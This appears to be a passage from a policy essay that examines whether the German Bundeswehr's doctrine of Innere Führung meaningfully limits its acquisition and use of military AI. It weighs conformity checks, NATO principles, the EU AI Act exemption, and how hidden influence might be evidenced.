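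Suppose Lieutenant Colonel Meinert's battalion is about to receive a new screen for approving strikes, which has passed its technical tests. A major proposes three more months of trials to find out whether tired operators notice laundry hanging in a farmyard. The project leader asks which law or NATO standard requires this, and the major cannot name one. He can only appeal to Innere Führung and argue that Corporal Behrens cannot answer for what he had no fair chance to see. If the trials go ahead, Innere Führung will have limited military AI. But the project leader can cite the aim of avoiding delay, and the major can cite only a general clause that sets out no procedure.

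### Duties that would exist anyway

The ministry is much stricter about testing and approval. No AI system may go into service until it has passed a conformity check and been authorised for use. The check covers laws, NATO's principles, ethical norms and basic democratic values, and the Bundeswehr must repeat it after every substantial change. High-risk systems must also pass "zero-failure tests" as a minimum. People who did not directly develop the system must validate it on data its developers did not use to train it.

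These duties limit military AI because a system that fails to meet them stays out of service. The aim of avoiding delay has little effect on a test with a clear pass mark, but far more on a vague requirement, which an official can interpret generously. This leaves open how many of the firm duties come even partly from Innere Führung.

| Duty in the AI concept | Would it exist without Innere Führung? |
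|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Yes, under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol |
| Lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability and less bias | Yes, Germany shares these principles with its NATO allies |
| Human judgement and control over the use of force | Yes, Germany promised this in the Paris Declaration |
| Conformity check and authorisation | Probably, since the ministry models them on NATO and EU rules |
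| Practice without AI in critical areas | Probably, since the ministry wants units to cope with enemy disruption |
| Training leaders to permit AI, limit it and answer for it | Perhaps not in this form |

The last row is the most likely to show a contribution from the doctrine. Any army wants leaders who can use AI, but training them to limit it as well is close to the old ideal of the officer who judges for himself. However, the ministry does not cite Innere Führung in its passage on training leaders, and it sets no penalty for poor training.

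The BMVg also tries to avoid one outside limit, the European Union's AI Act, which exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The ministry wants officials always to check how far this exemption applies, because disclosure under the Act could endanger secrets and its paperwork could slow the growth of the forces. It also warns that a system is not exempt merely because the ministry uses it, and promises to buy only systems that meet legal and ethical standards even where the exemption applies. That promise makes Innere Führung more important, because in exempt cases the ministry's own ethics replace rules that the EU would otherwise have imposed.

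The conformity check would be the obvious place to give the doctrine some force, since the ministry already includes ethical norms in it. If examiners also had to ask whether operators can see and question what they approve, authorisation would require the trial that the major now has to argue for.

### A flexible doctrine or a reassuring phrase?

Defenders of the doctrine can say that these tests measure the wrong thing, because Innere Führung was always meant to form people, and even medical ethics isn't expected to ban surgical instruments. Its effects should appear when Behrens holds fire because of some washing, or when Sergeant Yilmaz tells a captain that ninety seconds is too little. Markus Grübel and Sonja Müller argue in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) volume that the Bundeswehr cannot shut itself off from AI but must use it in line with the doctrine. The foundation has also published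 a formula for combining the two: as much Innere Führung in AI as possible, and as much AI in Innere Führung as necessary.

On this view, the doctrine's vagueness is an advantage. A list of forbidden machines from 2015 would be useless today, but soldiers who understand why responsibility matters can apply that understanding to weapons that do not yet exist. German law also supports them if they refuse, and has done so in at least one case involving computers. The Federal Administrative Court protected Major Pfaff when he would not work on Bundeswehr software, although his acquittal did not stop the software. His protection came from the constitution and the Soldiers Act, but the act and Innere Führung both come from the same attempt to build an army without blind obedience.

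Sceptics can answer that people cite the doctrine in response to concerns, but that citing it has no practical consequences. Critics who worry about trigger-happy pilots are told that German pilots have good values. Readers who look for ethics in the AI concept find a sentence about Innere Führung that sets no test. The doctrine is broad enough to support both arming drones to protect soldiers and restricting them to protect civilians. A ministry that both interprets the doctrine and buys the weapons will seldom find that the weapons conflict with it.

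The phrase can even do harm. If members of parliament believe that Behrens's character will protect the family at the farm, they have less reason to ask how much of the area he can see or how many drones he supervises.

The sceptics are more convincing on purchases so far, because party politics, money and the threat from Russia explain the outcome in both cases well enough without Innere Führung. The defenders' account of how individual soldiers behave is plausible but largely untested. The formula about possibility and necessity gives them little support, because almost any useful machine looks necessary in a war.

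### Limits that leave no trace

Innere Führung may limit military AI before anyone formally proposes a weapon, which makes its effect hard to see. An officer may never write a requirement for a drone that targets people by their body heat, because she knows her colleagues would find it unacceptable. An engineer may drop an idea after an informal conversation. Parliament then has no proposal to reject, and an outsider who counts rejected weapons would conclude that the doctrine has no effect.

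This objection to judging by refusals alone is serious, but it can shield the doctrine from all criticism. If a refusal proves that Innere Führung works, and the absence of refusals proves that it works even better, no evidence could count against it. Its defenders have to expect some trace of its influence, such as a struck-out requirement or a memo recording concerns.

Suppose that an effective doctrine would leave a trace in one project out of five, and that projects are independent. The chance of finding no trace would then be 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) for two projects, but only about 11 per cent for ten. The two purchases described above are therefore weak evidence about early limits, particularly since outsiders have not seen the files. A historian with access to ten projects could draw a much firmer conclusion.

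Comparing Germany with its allies is another way to look for hidden limits. The allies share most of the law and NATO's principles, so where German practice is stricter, the reason may be specific to Germany. One apparent example is Germany's practice of keeping drone pilots in the area of operations, which the BMVg itself contrasted with the practice of some other nations. But this may partly have reflected a lack of equipment rather than restraint, since Franke and Scheidt point out that in 2020 only the United States, Britain and to some extent China had the infrastructure to control such drones from home. A better comparison would use a case where Germany gave up something it could have had, such as a function that was already available.

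The ministry could provide such evidence without revealing secrets. For each new AI weapon, it could publish the number of functions that planners dropped or changed because of Innere Führung, and describe one of those functions once it is old enough to declassify. If the total were still zero after ten weapons, the ministry would struggle to describe the doctrine as a limit on what it buys.
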